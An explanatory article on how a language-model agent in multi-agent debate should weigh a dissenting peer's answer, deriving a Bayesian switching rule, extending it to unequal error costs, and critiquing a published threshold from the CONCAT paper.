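# When a confident language-model agent should switch to a dissenting peer's answer

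## The decision an agent faces when a peer disagrees

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to work through a task and return an answer. Developers often run several agents on one problem and let each read what the others wrote, hoping they will catch one another's mistakes. Eventually, two of them disagree. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that the answer to a multiple-choice question is A, but a peer that is right on 90% of such questions answers B. The agent must decide whether to keep A or switch to B.

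The choice between A and B depends on how likely each is to be correct once the agents' answers are known to differ. The 80% and 90% figures describe each agent before that comparison. A and B cannot both be correct, and the figures add up to more than 100%, so at least one must fall after the comparison. The agent therefore can't settle the choice just by noting that 80% is high or that 90% is higher. The updated probabilities depend on details the case leaves open, such as how many other options the question has and whether the two agents tend to make the same mistakes.

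The *focal agent* is the agent that has to decide, and the *challenger* is the peer with the different answer. The focal agent's *confidence*, c, is the probability that its answer is correct before it hears the challenger. The *challenger reliability*, q, is the probability that the challenger's answer is correct before anyone compares the two answers. In the example, c is 0.8 and q is 0.9.

### Multi-agent debate

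Much of the research on this decision concerns multi-agent debate. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) set out the basic procedure. Several copies of a model each answer the question alone. A program then copies the other agents' responses into each agent's prompt and requests an updated answer. This exchange runs for one or more rounds. Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds to save computing, though they saw further gains with more agents or more rounds. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li write that the group's final answer is typically the one most agents give after the last round.

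In a worked example from 2023, two agents disagree about how many gems are in a treasure chest, and only one of them should switch. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Working alone, one agent arrives at 225 gems by guessing, while the other calculates the correct total, 595. After reading its peer's solution, the mistaken agent corrects the number of rubies but gets the emeralds wrong and arrives at 560. It adopts 595 only after a further exchange. The other agent keeps 595 throughout.

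In early tests on arithmetic expressions with six two-digit numbers, a single ChatGPT-based agent got 67.0% right, a majority vote among agents got 69.0%, and debate got 81.8%. Du and colleagues also noticed that the agents were rather "agreeable" and suspected that their training was the cause. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

### What an exchange can do to an answer

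After an exchange, an agent's answer can change from wrong to correct, change from correct to wrong, stay correct, or stay wrong. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CONCAT*, sorted pairs of debating agents into these four outcomes on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and found that wrong-to-correct changes never made up more than 17% of the pairs. This share understates how often an exchange helps an agent that starts out wrong, because the total also includes cases in which the agent was right from the start and had nothing to gain.

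The wrong-to-wrong outcome also includes cases where an agent switches from one wrong answer to another. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave five GPT-4o agents questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, and looked at the questions on which the agents disagreed. They first measured how often an agent changed its answer when it reconsidered without seeing its peers' answers. This happened in 37% of cases, so a change after a debate is weak evidence that a peer caused it. In 960 of the cases where an agent kept its answer in this control, it switched to a peer's answer after seeing what its peers had chosen. Of those switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

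Only the corrections and the new errors affect accuracy, and their balance depends on how good the agents were to begin with. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, writes the effect of one round as

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × g − p × h,

where p is the accuracy before the round, g the rate at which wrong answers become correct, and h the rate at which correct answers become wrong. The exchange does harm once p exceeds g/(g + h). To put numbers on it, suppose that agents correct 30% of their wrong answers and abandon 10% of their correct ones. The break-even accuracy is then 75%. A group that starts at 60% gains six points from the round, and a group that starts at 90% loses six, although its members respond to their peers in exactly the same way. The formula treats g and h as constants, which real debates do not respect. When Hao and colleagues controlled what an agent's four peers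 answered, accuracy was 14.0% with one correct peer and 61.2% with two.

A stubborn agent, with g and h both at zero, never loses a correct answer to a mistaken peer and never learns from a correct one. An agent that always yields is as accurate as its peers, whatever it knew itself. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured these two failings separately in 23 open-weight models. *Resistance* is the rate at which a model keeps a correct answer against wrong peers, and *receptivity* is the rate at which it adopts a correct answer from peers after an error. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, a single wrong peer overturned 11.2% of the models' correct answers, and a unanimous group of four overturned 22.8%. The strongest published prompt against yielding raised resistance by 7.9 points but lowered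 receptivity by 15.3. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the dissenting peers are right, which a general instruction to stand firm does not take into account.

Debate can corrupt right answers more often than it corrects wrong ones. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested ten line-ups of small and mid-sized models on common-sense questions, and in all ten the majority vote was less accurate after debate than before. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) reports that on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, correct agents were more likely to switch to a wrong answer than wrong agents were to switch to the correct one under two standard debate methods. This may be partly because some wrong agents have no correct peer to learn from, rather than because correct agents are gullible. In the GPT-4o experiment, 49% of the agents that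 started out wrong and held steady in the control had no correct peer.

### Confidence, odds and Bayes' rule

To do better than consistently favoring its own answer or the challenger's, the focal agent has to weigh the challenger's answer as evidence, starting with confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out a subjectivist account in which a probability measures how strongly someone believes a hypothesis. A language model's confidence is useful only if it also matches how often the model is right, so that answers given at 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time.

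The effect of evidence is easier to calculate with odds than with probabilities. The *odds* of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, p/(1 − p). An agent that is 80% sure of its answer has odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. *Log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds, so they are zero at a probability of 50%, positive above it and negative below it.

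| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 |

The strength of a piece of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The probability corresponding to the new odds is the *posterior*.

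An example without a peer illustrates the rule. An agent is 80% sure of its answer and runs an automatic check that flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. Among 100 such answers, the check would flag 8 of the 80 correct ones and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. If the check flags the agent's answer, the agent's confidence should therefore drop to 8/20, or 40%. In odds form, multiplying the prior odds of 4 to 1 by the likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.60, or 1/6, gives odds of 0.67, which is again 40%. If the check doesn't flag the answer, the agent's confidence should rise to 90%, since 72 of the 80 unflagged answers are correct.

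With log-odds, the multiplication becomes addition. The flag lowers the agent's log-odds by about 1.8, from 1.4 to −0.4. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an entry in an online mathematics reference, recommends this form because it makes the strength of evidence easier to grasp. Percentages can mislead about that strength. Moving from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while moving from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, so the one-point increase requires stronger evidence than the ten-point increase. The agent can include a challenger's answer in the same way as the flag once it can say how probable that answer would be if its own were correct and how probable if its own were wrong.

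### The published threshold and three separate questions

An appendix to the CONCAT paper, from May 2026, gives a formula for how reliable a challenger must be for an agent to gain from reading its answer. Ma and colleagues wanted to make multi-agent systems more efficient by having fewer agents read one another. Their method groups agents by answer, picks the most confident member of each group as its leader, predicts for each pair of leaders how much one would gain from reading the other, and cuts the links with the least predicted gain. In the theory behind that prediction, the gain changes from negative to positive when the challenger's reliability reaches c²/(1 − 2c + 2c²). The threshold was therefore meant to help choose which agents should read which others, whereas an agent that has already read a dissenting answer must decide whether to switch to it.

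Three questions are easy to confuse: whether to switch, how confident to be afterwards, and whether hearing the peer was worth the resources it used. The automatic check shows how they differ. Suppose the question has only two possible answers, and after the flag the agent's original answer has a 40% chance of being correct and the alternative has a 60% chance. The agent should switch, even though its confidence will fall from 80% to 60%. If it switched only when it ended up more confident than before, it would keep an answer that is probably wrong. The CONCAT threshold marks the point at which the agent ends up more confident than before, so it cannot simply be used as the rule for switching.

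The agent has to judge the value of running the check before it knows the result. Of 100 answers, 80 pass, and 72 of these are correct. The check flags the other 20, and switching on those yields 12 correct answers. That makes 84 correct answers, against 80 without the check, so the check adds four percentage points of accuracy on average, even though every flag lowers the agent's confidence. Whether that gain is worthwhile depends on the resources the check requires.

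In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), debate among small open models used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, as agents correcting their own work in isolation. Nearly all the extra tokens came from reading other agents' messages. Hao and colleagues found that reading peers' full reasoning took 57% more tokens than reconsidering alone but did not improve accuracy. Across 4,900 questions, the majority vote reached 77.35% under both methods. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading peers' reasoning corrected 107 group answers and made 107 others wrong. However, the agents were five copies of one model in a single round, and a challenger that knows something the focal agent does not could help much more.

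The benefit of debate also seems to vary with the focal agent's confidence. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) describes a system that classifies how the parts of an argument relate to one another. Sending every case to debate improved 249 predictions and worsened 236. When the first prediction was uncertain, debate improved 54 predictions and worsened 41, but when it was confident, 62% of the 49 changes were for the worse. These counts are small and come from one unusual task, and the difference between 54 and 41 could be chance. Still, the pattern is consistent with the idea that a confident agent needs a better reason to change its answer.

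## Deriving the switching rule for one challenger

If an agent is 80% sure of A and a 90% reliable challenger answers B, the agent can calculate how likely each answer is to be correct by making a few assumptions about the question and the two agents. The calculation shows that the agent should switch when the challenger's reliability, q, exceeds its own confidence, c.

### The assumptions

The derivation assumes that the question has exactly two candidate answers, one of which is correct. When two agents disagree about a yes-or-no question, for example, exactly one of them is right. With four options, both could be wrong, so the calculation is different.

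The agent's 80% and the challenger's 90% both match how often each is actually right.

Given the correct answer, the agents err independently, so a mistake by one does not change the probability of a mistake by the other. Two copies of the same model may well fail this condition, because the same gaps in training can cause errors in both.

The challenger must also be equally reliable whichever answer is correct. Suppose "no" is the correct answer to 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions. A challenger that always answers "no" is 90% reliable, but its answer carries no information about any particular question, so an agent that is 80% sure of "yes" would have no reason to switch.

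Finally, the two possible mistakes cost the same. Abandoning a correct answer is exactly as bad as keeping a wrong one.

Ma and colleagues use almost the same setup in the appendix to the CONCAT paper. They score a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, restrict the agent to its own answer and the challenger's, and treat the agents' beliefs as independent given the correct answer. They also take the challenger's stated confidence as the agent's estimate of q. The switching rule doesn't require this, because it works with any accurate estimate of q.

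### From the assumptions to the rule

Suppose the two agents answer 1,000 questions under these conditions, with c = 0.8 and q = 0.9 on every question. Because the agents err independently, these values determine how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurs.

| | Challenger correct | Challenger wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent correct** | 720 | 80 |
| **Agent wrong** | 180 | 20 |

The agents give the same answer on 740 questions, 720 that both get right and 20 that both get wrong. On the other 260, where they disagree, the agent is right 80 times and the challenger 180 times, so the challenger's answer is correct with probability 180/260, or 69%. The agent should switch to B with 69% confidence.

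Bayes' rule gives the same result for any c and q. Before the challenger answers, the agent is correct with probability c. If the agent is correct, the challenger disagrees only if it makes a mistake, which has probability 1 − q. If the agent is wrong, the challenger disagrees when it is right, which has probability q. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood gives the joint probability that the hypothesis is true and the challenger dissents.

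| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of dissent | Joint probability | With c = 0.8, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's answer is correct | c | 1 − q | c(1 − q) | 0.08 |
| The challenger's answer is correct | 1 − c | q | (1 − c)q | 0.18 |

Dividing by the sum of the joints turns each of them into a posterior. For the challenger's answer,

posterior = (1 − c)q / [c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q],

which is 0.18/0.26, or 0.69, in the example.

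The agent should pick the answer with the larger joint probability, so it should switch when (1 − c)q > c(1 − q). Multiplying out both sides gives q − cq > c − cq, and removing cq from each leaves

q > c.

The term that cancels, cq, is the probability that both agents are correct, and a disagreement has already ruled that case out.

The posterior odds of the challenger's answer are odds(q)/odds(c), which here is 9/4, or 2.25 to 1. This again corresponds to 69%. The agent is now less sure of B than it was of A, so this challenger falls short of the CONCAT threshold, but B is still more than twice as likely as A to be correct.

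An agent should keep its answer if the challenger is weak enough. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked language models two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, then told them what an adviser with a stated accuracy had answered. They used the same two-hypothesis calculation to work out how confident an ideal reasoner would be after the advice. In one of their examples, the adviser is right 70% of the time and disagrees with the model. If the model starts out 80% sure, the joint probabilities are 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for its own answer and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for the adviser's. The model should keep its answer, but its confidence should fall to 0.24/0.38, or 63%.

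If the challenger is also 80% reliable, both joint probabilities are 0.16, so each answer has a 50% chance of being correct and the agent can pick either.

The table below gives the calculated probability that the challenger's answer is correct when it disagrees with the agent's. The agent should switch when this probability is above 50%.

| Agent's confidence | q = 0.60 | q = 0.70 | q = 0.80 | q = 0.90 | q = 0.95 |
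|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.60 | 50% | 61% | 73% | 86% | 93% |
| c = 0.70 | 39% | 50% | 63% | 79% | 89% |
| c = 0.80 | 27% | 37% | 50% | 69% | 83% |
| c = 0.90 | 14% | 21% | 31% | 50% | 68% |
| c = 0.95 | 7% | 11% | 17% | 32% | 50% |

Two agents that are each right 95% of the time would disagree on fewer than one question in ten. When they do, each answer has a 50% chance of being right, because their equal records cancel out.

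### Why a confident agent needs a stronger challenge

In log-odds, the dissent subtracts a fixed amount from the agent's support for its own answer:

new log-odds = log-odds(c) − log-odds(q).

A challenger that is 90% reliable subtracts 2.20 from an agent's log-odds. An agent that is 80% sure starts at 1.39 and ends at −0.81, a probability of 31%, so it should switch. An agent that is 99% sure starts at 4.60 and ends at 2.40, or 92%, so it should stay. Both agents give the challenger's answer the same weight, even though the first loses 49 percentage points of confidence and the second loses only 7.

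An example shows why this is reasonable. In 1,000 questions, an agent that is right 99% of the time makes 10 mistakes, while a challenger that is right 90% of the time makes 100. Of the 108 questions on which they disagree, the agent is right on 99 and the challenger on 9. When two agents disagree, the one that makes fewer mistakes is less likely to be wrong. An agent that is 99% confident in its answer should therefore switch only if the challenger is wrong on fewer than 1 question in 100.

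Even an agent that rightly keeps its answer should become less sure of it, because any challenger that does better than chance has positive log-odds, which its dissent subtracts from the agent's own. If the 80% agent kept its full confidence after a 70% reliable challenger disagreed, it would be overconfident, because only 63% of the answers it kept would be correct. When the same challenger agrees, the agent's confidence should rise from 80% to 90%. The challenger agrees on 62% of questions and dissents on 38%, so the agent's confidence across all questions still averages 80%. An agent that raised its confidence after agreement but didn't lower it after dissent would therefore be overconfident on average, even if it always reported the more probable answer.

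On a two-option question, a challenger with a reliability of 50% is no better than a coin flip, so its answer should not change the agent's confidence. If its reliability is below 50%, its disagreement should make the agent more confident. For example, disagreement from a challenger that is right only 40% of the time should raise the agent's confidence from 80% to 86%.

### When the two mistakes have different costs

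Often one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose an agent concludes that a program still needs a file, and a challenger says the file is safe to delete. If the agent wrongly switches, the user loses a file the program needs, whereas if it wrongly stays, the user wastes some disk space.

Let λ be the cost of abandoning a correct answer divided by the cost of keeping a wrong one. The expected cost of switching is then proportional to λ × c(1 − q), and the expected cost of staying to (1 − c)q. The agent should switch when the second is larger, which gives

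odds(q) > λ × odds(c).

For c = 0.8 and λ = 2, the challenger's odds must exceed 8 to 1, so the threshold rises from 0.8 to 8/9, or 0.889. The 90% reliable challenger is just above that. At λ = 3 the threshold is 0.923, so the agent should keep its own answer. If losing the file is 100 times as bad as wasting the space, the challenger must be right more than 99.75% of the time.

| Agent's confidence | Threshold at λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
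|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.882 |
| c = 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0.952 |
| c = 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.978 |

When keeping a wrong answer is the worse mistake, λ is below 1 and the threshold falls. At λ = 0.5, the 80% agent should switch to any challenger that is right more than two-thirds of the time.

These costs affect what the agent does, but they aren't evidence about which answer is correct. At λ = 3, the agent should act on A even though it believes there is a 69% chance that B is right. If it reports its confidence in B to a user or to other agents, it should report 69%, because they would mistake a number lowered out of caution for evidence against B.

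### Precedents in voting and epistemology

Comparing q with c is the two-voter case of a known result about voting. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, asked how a group should choose between two alternatives when some members are better judges than others. If the members judge independently and neither alternative is more likely at the outset, the most accurate method is a weighted vote in which each person's weight is proportional to their log-odds of being right. When two voters disagree, the one with the larger weight decides. An agent can treat its own answer as a vote with a weight of 1.39 and the challenger's as one with a weight of 2.20.

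One of Shapley and Grofman's examples has three voters who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. Their weights, in natural log-odds, are 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85. The best voter outweighs the other two together and should decide alone, with 70% accuracy. By calculation, a simple majority would be right only 67% of the time. If the weakest voter improves to 65%, the other two voters can outvote the best one, and a simple majority becomes the best method, at 72%. The improvement can change the result of the weighted vote, but it doesn't change the other voters' weights. Similarly, a challenger's dissent subtracts the same amount from an agent's log-odds regardless of the agent's confidence.

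Shapley and Grofman note that researchers working on pattern recognition and automata had found the mathematics before them. Nitzan and Paroush also reached the result independently and published it in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman's theorem treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but they also anticipate the unequal case. They observe that a group with a reason to favor one alternative, such as a reluctance to amend its constitution often, should require more than a bare weighted majority. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* generalizes this link between the best voting rule, the voters' competence and the decision maker's preferences.

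Voting theory settles which answer to choose. The closest precedent for how confident the agent should be afterwards comes from epistemology. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) looked for a simple way to revise a credence, or degree of belief, on learning someone else's in *Updating on the Credences of Others*. Full Bayesian updating requires a person to have expectations about every opinion a stranger might report. Their shortcut, Upco, multiplies the two people's odds for the same proposition. The agent's odds for A are 4 to 1. A challenger that is 90% sure of B is 10% sure of A, so its odds for A are 1 to 9. Multiplying these gives odds of 4 to 9, which is a probability of 31%, as before.

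Upco matches Bayes' rule if high credences are suitably more common when the proposition is true. In one of the paper's examples, a peer rounds its credence to the nearest tenth. The chance that it reports 10% is 1 in 55 if A is true and 9 in 55 if A is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/9, the same as the peer's odds. The paper traces the formula to an 1857 article by George Boole on testimony. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) draws on a proof that, for opinions about objective chances, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

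The agent could average probabilities instead of multiplying odds. Averaging 80% and 10% gives the agent's original answer 45% and B 55%. Averaging also favors B exactly when q exceeds c, so on a two-option question with equal costs both methods lead to the same answer. But they give different probabilities, which can change the decision when costs are unequal. At λ = 2, the agent should switch only if B is at least two-thirds likely, so an agent that averages would stay while one that multiplies would switch. Averaging also can't raise confidence above the higher of the two figures, even when two independent judgments agree. If two doctors independently settle on the same dose, one with 97% confidence and the other with 96%, Easwaran and colleagues argue that both should become more confident. Their rule gives 99.8%.

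Their paper warns that someone's degree of belief in a claim generally differs from their reliability in asserting it. So if a challenger reports 90% confidence but is right on only 70% of such questions, q is 0.7, and the 80% agent should keep its answer.

### Following the more confident of two people

If c and q never changed, the 80% agent would always defer to the 90% challenger and would be right 90% of the time, the same as the challenger alone. The rule can beat the better agent only if the agents' relative strengths vary from question to question. Suppose two agents are each 90% confident on half of the questions and 60% confident on the other half, independently of each other. Each is right 75% of the time alone. If they follow whichever is more confident on each question, they use a 90% answer on three-quarters of the questions and a 60% answer on the rest, and their accuracy rises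 to 82.5%.

*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) tested this method on 38 people, who judged which of two displays contained an odd item and rated their confidence. Koriat put the ratings on a common scale so that habitually confident people wouldn't dominate, then paired the participants without letting them talk and took the more confident member's answer to each question. The better member of each pair averaged 67.82% correct, and the more confident answers averaged 69.88%. The gain is small, but it appeared in 18 of the 19 pairs.

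Following the more confident member lowers accuracy on questions that most people get wrong. Koriat deliberately included such questions in tasks that asked which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. On items that most people judged correctly, following the more confident member raised accuracy to 85.87%, compared with 82.48% for the better member. On the misleading items, it lowered accuracy to 19.87%, compared with 26.60% for the better member, and following the *less* confident member would have been best, at 31.89%. In Koriat's everyday example, when two people disagree about whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

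In Koriat's explanation, people consult a sample of the clues that come to mind, and their confidence depends on how consistently those clues favor one answer. People with similar experience share the same stock of clues, so they are more confident in the answers most people would give, which are usually correct. When a widely shared clue misleads, it makes people both wrong and confident. This breaks two of the switching rule's assumptions, that confidence matches accuracy and that errors are independent. On such a question, c and q are both inflated. If misleading questions are uncommon, someone who can't identify them will still generally do well by following the more confident person.

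In a follow-up, *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015), 40 pairs of students judged lines individually and then agreed on a joint answer. Discussion improved accuracy on the ordinary items and reduced it on the misleading ones, in both cases by more than relying on confidence alone would have. It also made the students more confident in their wrong answers on the misleading items. A second experiment with geographical statements gave very similar results.

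Neither task allowed one student to prove a point to the other. Koriat contrasts them with experiments on reasoning problems by Trouche, Sander and Mercier. In those experiments, many people who read a good argument against their answer switched to the correct one however confident they had been, and groups tended to adopt a correct answer even when its supporter was less confident than the others. The switching rule treats a challenger's answer as a vote without a supporting argument. If the challenger also supplies an argument that the agent can check, the agent should take it into account as further evidence before comparing c with q.

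### Equal weight or standing firm

Philosophers have long disputed how much a person should move toward an "epistemic peer", someone who has the same evidence and is equally good at judging it. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) defends the "equal weight view", which tells people to set aside their own reasoning about the disputed question and ask how likely they would have thought themselves to be right in a disagreement of this kind. They may take into account the conditions each side worked in and how confident each side was. The answer is 50% against a peer but lower against someone more reliable, so the view doesn't always require splitting the difference. For the 80% agent facing the 90% challenger, the answer is 80 out of 260, or 31%, so under these assumptions the switching rule follows from Elga's view.

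Elga's main argument concerns two equally good judges who watch a long series of horse races. Suppose one of them assumes a 70% chance of being right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, that judge will expect to have been right about 70 times and will conclude that the other is the poorer judge, without learning the result of any race. Elga finds this absurd. An agent that gave its own answers a fixed bonus would make the same mistake. If it also used its disagreements to re-estimate q, it would trust the challenger less each time.

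The bonus can change which answer the agent chooses. Claiming 70% against an equally reliable peer multiplies odds(c) by 7/3. This raises the 80% agent's odds to 9.3 to 1, just above the challenger's 9 to 1, so the agent would keep A. The formula looks the same as the one for mistakes that do unequal harm, but there a λ above 1 reflects the harm a mistake would do, whereas the bonus raises the probability assigned to an answer merely because the agent produced it.

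Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, reaches a similar conclusion. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should give the two figures roughly equal credence. In another of his cases, two doctors disagree about a diagnosis. One puts theory A at 65% and theory B at 35%, and the other has the figures reversed. The switching rule puts both theories at 50%. If the treatment for A is excruciating and the one for B is not, the difference in pain can then settle the choice.

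Christensen attributes to Richard Foley the objection that the disagreement itself discredits the other person, who now seems unreliable from one's own point of view. The disagreement does lower the challenger's chance of being right, from 90% to 69%, but the 69% already fully accounts for it. An agent that lowered q because the challenger disagreed and then applied the rule would count the disagreement twice.

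An agent can lower q without double counting if the challenger's answer is suspicious for some reason beyond the disagreement itself. In Elga's version of the restaurant case, one friend says that a share of a modest dinner comes to $28 and the other says $280. The first friend can reasonably stand firm, because answers that look absurd are usually wrong, even when they come from someone with a good record. In such a case, q is the challenger's reliability when its answer looks absurd to the agent. This reason to stand firm can disappear if the challenger finds the agent's answer equally absurd.

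Kelly's *The epistemic significance of disagreement* takes the steadfast side and denies that known disagreement is a good reason for skepticism. Elga cites Kelly for a related position, which he calls the right-reasons view. On this view, whoever judged the evidence correctly may keep their conclusion, and whoever misjudged it should change. If good judgment always led to the correct answer, an agent following this view would keep A in the 80 disagreements where it is right and switch in the other 180. It would get all 260 right, but it is 80% confident in every one and can't tell from its confidence when to switch. If it stands firm in every disagreement, it gets 800 of the 1,000 questions right, against 900 if it switches in every disagreement. The right-reasons view may be correct about which agent reasoned well, but an agent can't use it to decide whether to switch unless it already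 knows which one did.

Kelly (2010) raises a stronger objection, that the equal weight view lets facts about what people believe swamp the evidence they started from. He grants that the view can seem almost trivially true when two people with equally good eyesight watch the same finish line. A language-model agent still has its original evidence after a disagreement, since it can reread the question and check both solutions. Suppose it runs the automatic check described earlier on the challenger's answer, B, and the check flags it. A flag divides an answer's odds by six, so if the check's errors are independent of both agents' errors, the odds for B fall from 2.25 to 0.375, and the agent should go back to A with 73% confidence.

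## The published threshold function and what it measures

For an agent that is 80% sure of its answer, the CONCAT threshold is 0.941, well above the 0.8 at which the agent should switch. Ma and colleagues start from the same joint probabilities as the switching rule, c(1 − q) for the agent's answer and (1 − c)q for the challenger's. The switching rule compares these two probabilities, whereas the CONCAT formula compares the better answer's posterior with the agent's confidence before it heard the challenger.

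### The assumptions and the benefit score

The first of the appendix's four assumptions, A1, is that an agent's confidence is its own probability of being correct. Ma and colleagues approximate it by averaging the probabilities that the language model assigns to the tokens of its response. The derivation of the switching rule used the other three assumptions. A2 limits the choice to two answers, A3 makes the agents' beliefs independent, and A4 uses the challenger's confidence as the estimate of q.

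Ma and colleagues multiply the challenger's confidence by one minus the similarity of the two answers before using it. This leaves the confidence unchanged when the answers have nothing in common, but two computer programs can overlap. If a challenger is 95% sure of a program whose similarity to the agent's is 0.4, the formula uses 0.57. None of the four assumptions supports this adjustment, since two programs can share most of their text and differ in the one line that makes one of them fail. The calculations below set the similarity to zero, so q is the challenger's reliability.

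Since a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the agent's expected utility before the exchange is c. After it, the agent picks the answer with the larger posterior. The benefit, b, is the difference:

b = max[c(1 − q), (1 − c)q] / Z − c,

where Z = c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q is the probability that the two agents disagree. For c = 0.8 and q = 0.9, b is 0.18/0.26 − 0.8, or −0.108.

### From the benefit to the threshold

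When q exceeds c, the challenger's answer has the larger posterior, so b is positive if

(1 − c)q / Z > c.

Multiplying both sides by Z and expanding gives

q − cq > c² + cq − 2c²q.

Collecting the terms in q gives q(1 − 2c + 2c²) > c², and therefore

q > c² / (1 − 2c + 2c²).

The denominator equals c² + (1 − c)², so the odds at the threshold are c²/(1 − c)², the square of the agent's own odds. In log-odds, the condition becomes

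log-odds(q) > 2 × log-odds(c).

An agent that is 80% confident in A starts with log-odds of 1.39 in favor of A. A challenger with log-odds of 1.39 in favor of B brings this down to zero, where A and B are equally likely and the agent is on the point of switching. The challenger needs another 1.39 to make B as probable as A was at the start, which explains the factor of two.

| Agent's confidence | Switching threshold | CONCAT threshold | Agent's errors per 1,000 questions | Challenger's errors per 1,000 at the CONCAT threshold |
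|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.692 | 400 | 308 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.845 | 300 | 155 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.941 | 200 | 59 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.988 | 100 | 12 |

The CONCAT threshold becomes demanding at high confidence, even though the gap between the thresholds looks small. If the agent is 90% confident, a challenger can make only about one-eighth as many mistakes as the agent. If the agent is 99% confident, the challenger can make only about one mistake in 9,800 questions.

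### Switching with less confidence than before

An agent that is 80% confident in its answer A should switch to a challenger's answer B when the challenger's reliability, q, is between 0.8 and 0.941, although it will be less sure of B than it was of A. When q is 0.9, B has a 69% chance of being correct. The benefit, b, is negative because 69% is less than the original 80%. But the disagreement has already lowered A's chance to 31%, so switching raises the agent's chance of being right from 31% to 69%. Over the earlier 1,000 questions, an agent that switched only when b was positive would get 100 fewer correct answers than one that switched at every disagreement.

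Refusing to switch does the most harm when the challenger is just below the CONCAT threshold. At the threshold, B has probability c and A has probability 1 − c. An agent that was 90% sure of A and refuses a challenger just below 0.988 therefore keeps an answer that has about a 10% chance of being correct.

The problem remains if the program withholds the challenger's message. In CONCAT, the program collects and groups the answers before it decides which links to cut. If it cuts this link, the agent will keep reporting 80% confidence in A on a set of questions where A is right 31% of the time. Ma and colleagues discard every link with a negative score and write that with a negative b, "communication is predicted to reduce expected correctness", but that prediction is wrong for c = 0.8 and q = 0.9.

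A probability can be a better guide after new evidence lowers it. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) recounts an example that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published in 1931. Someone draws a card from a full pack and lays it face down. The chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13, or 23%. A closer look then reveals a mark on the back, and only one in five of the marked cards is a jack, queen or king. The probability falls to 20%, and a person betting on the card should use this lower figure.

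### Testing the propositions

Ma and colleagues state that b is positive exactly when q is above the threshold (Proposition 1), always rises with q and always falls with c (Proposition 2), and is zero only at the threshold (Proposition 3). The table below gives b for an agent with c = 0.8 that has just encountered a disagreement. The last column shows how much switching raises the agent's chance of being right, or zero if switching doesn't raise it.

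| Challenger reliability | More probable answer | Its probability | b | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | A | 90% | +0.103 | 0 |
| 0.50 | A | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | A | 73% | −0.073 | 0 |
| 0.70 | A | 63% | −0.168 | 0 |
| 0.80 | A or B | 50% | −0.300 | 0 |
| 0.90 | B | 69% | −0.108 | 0.385 |
| 0.941 | B | 80% | 0 | 0.600 |
| 0.95 | B | 83% | +0.026 | 0.652 |
| 0.99 | B | 96% | +0.161 | 0.922 |

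Proposition 1 fails at q = 0.3, where the challenger's dissent supports A. The agent's confidence rises to 90% and b is positive, even though q is far below 0.941. Proposition 3 fails at q = 0.5, because the dissent is then equivalent to a coin flip and doesn't change the agent's confidence.

Proposition 2 fails across a wider range. As q rises from 0.5 to 0.8, b falls from 0 to −0.3, because the agent keeps A throughout and a more reliable challenger lowers its confidence more. The claim about c fails for a similar reason. Against a 90% reliable challenger, b is −0.40 for a 90% confident agent and −0.27 for a 95% confident one, since the more confident agent loses less confidence when it keeps its answer.

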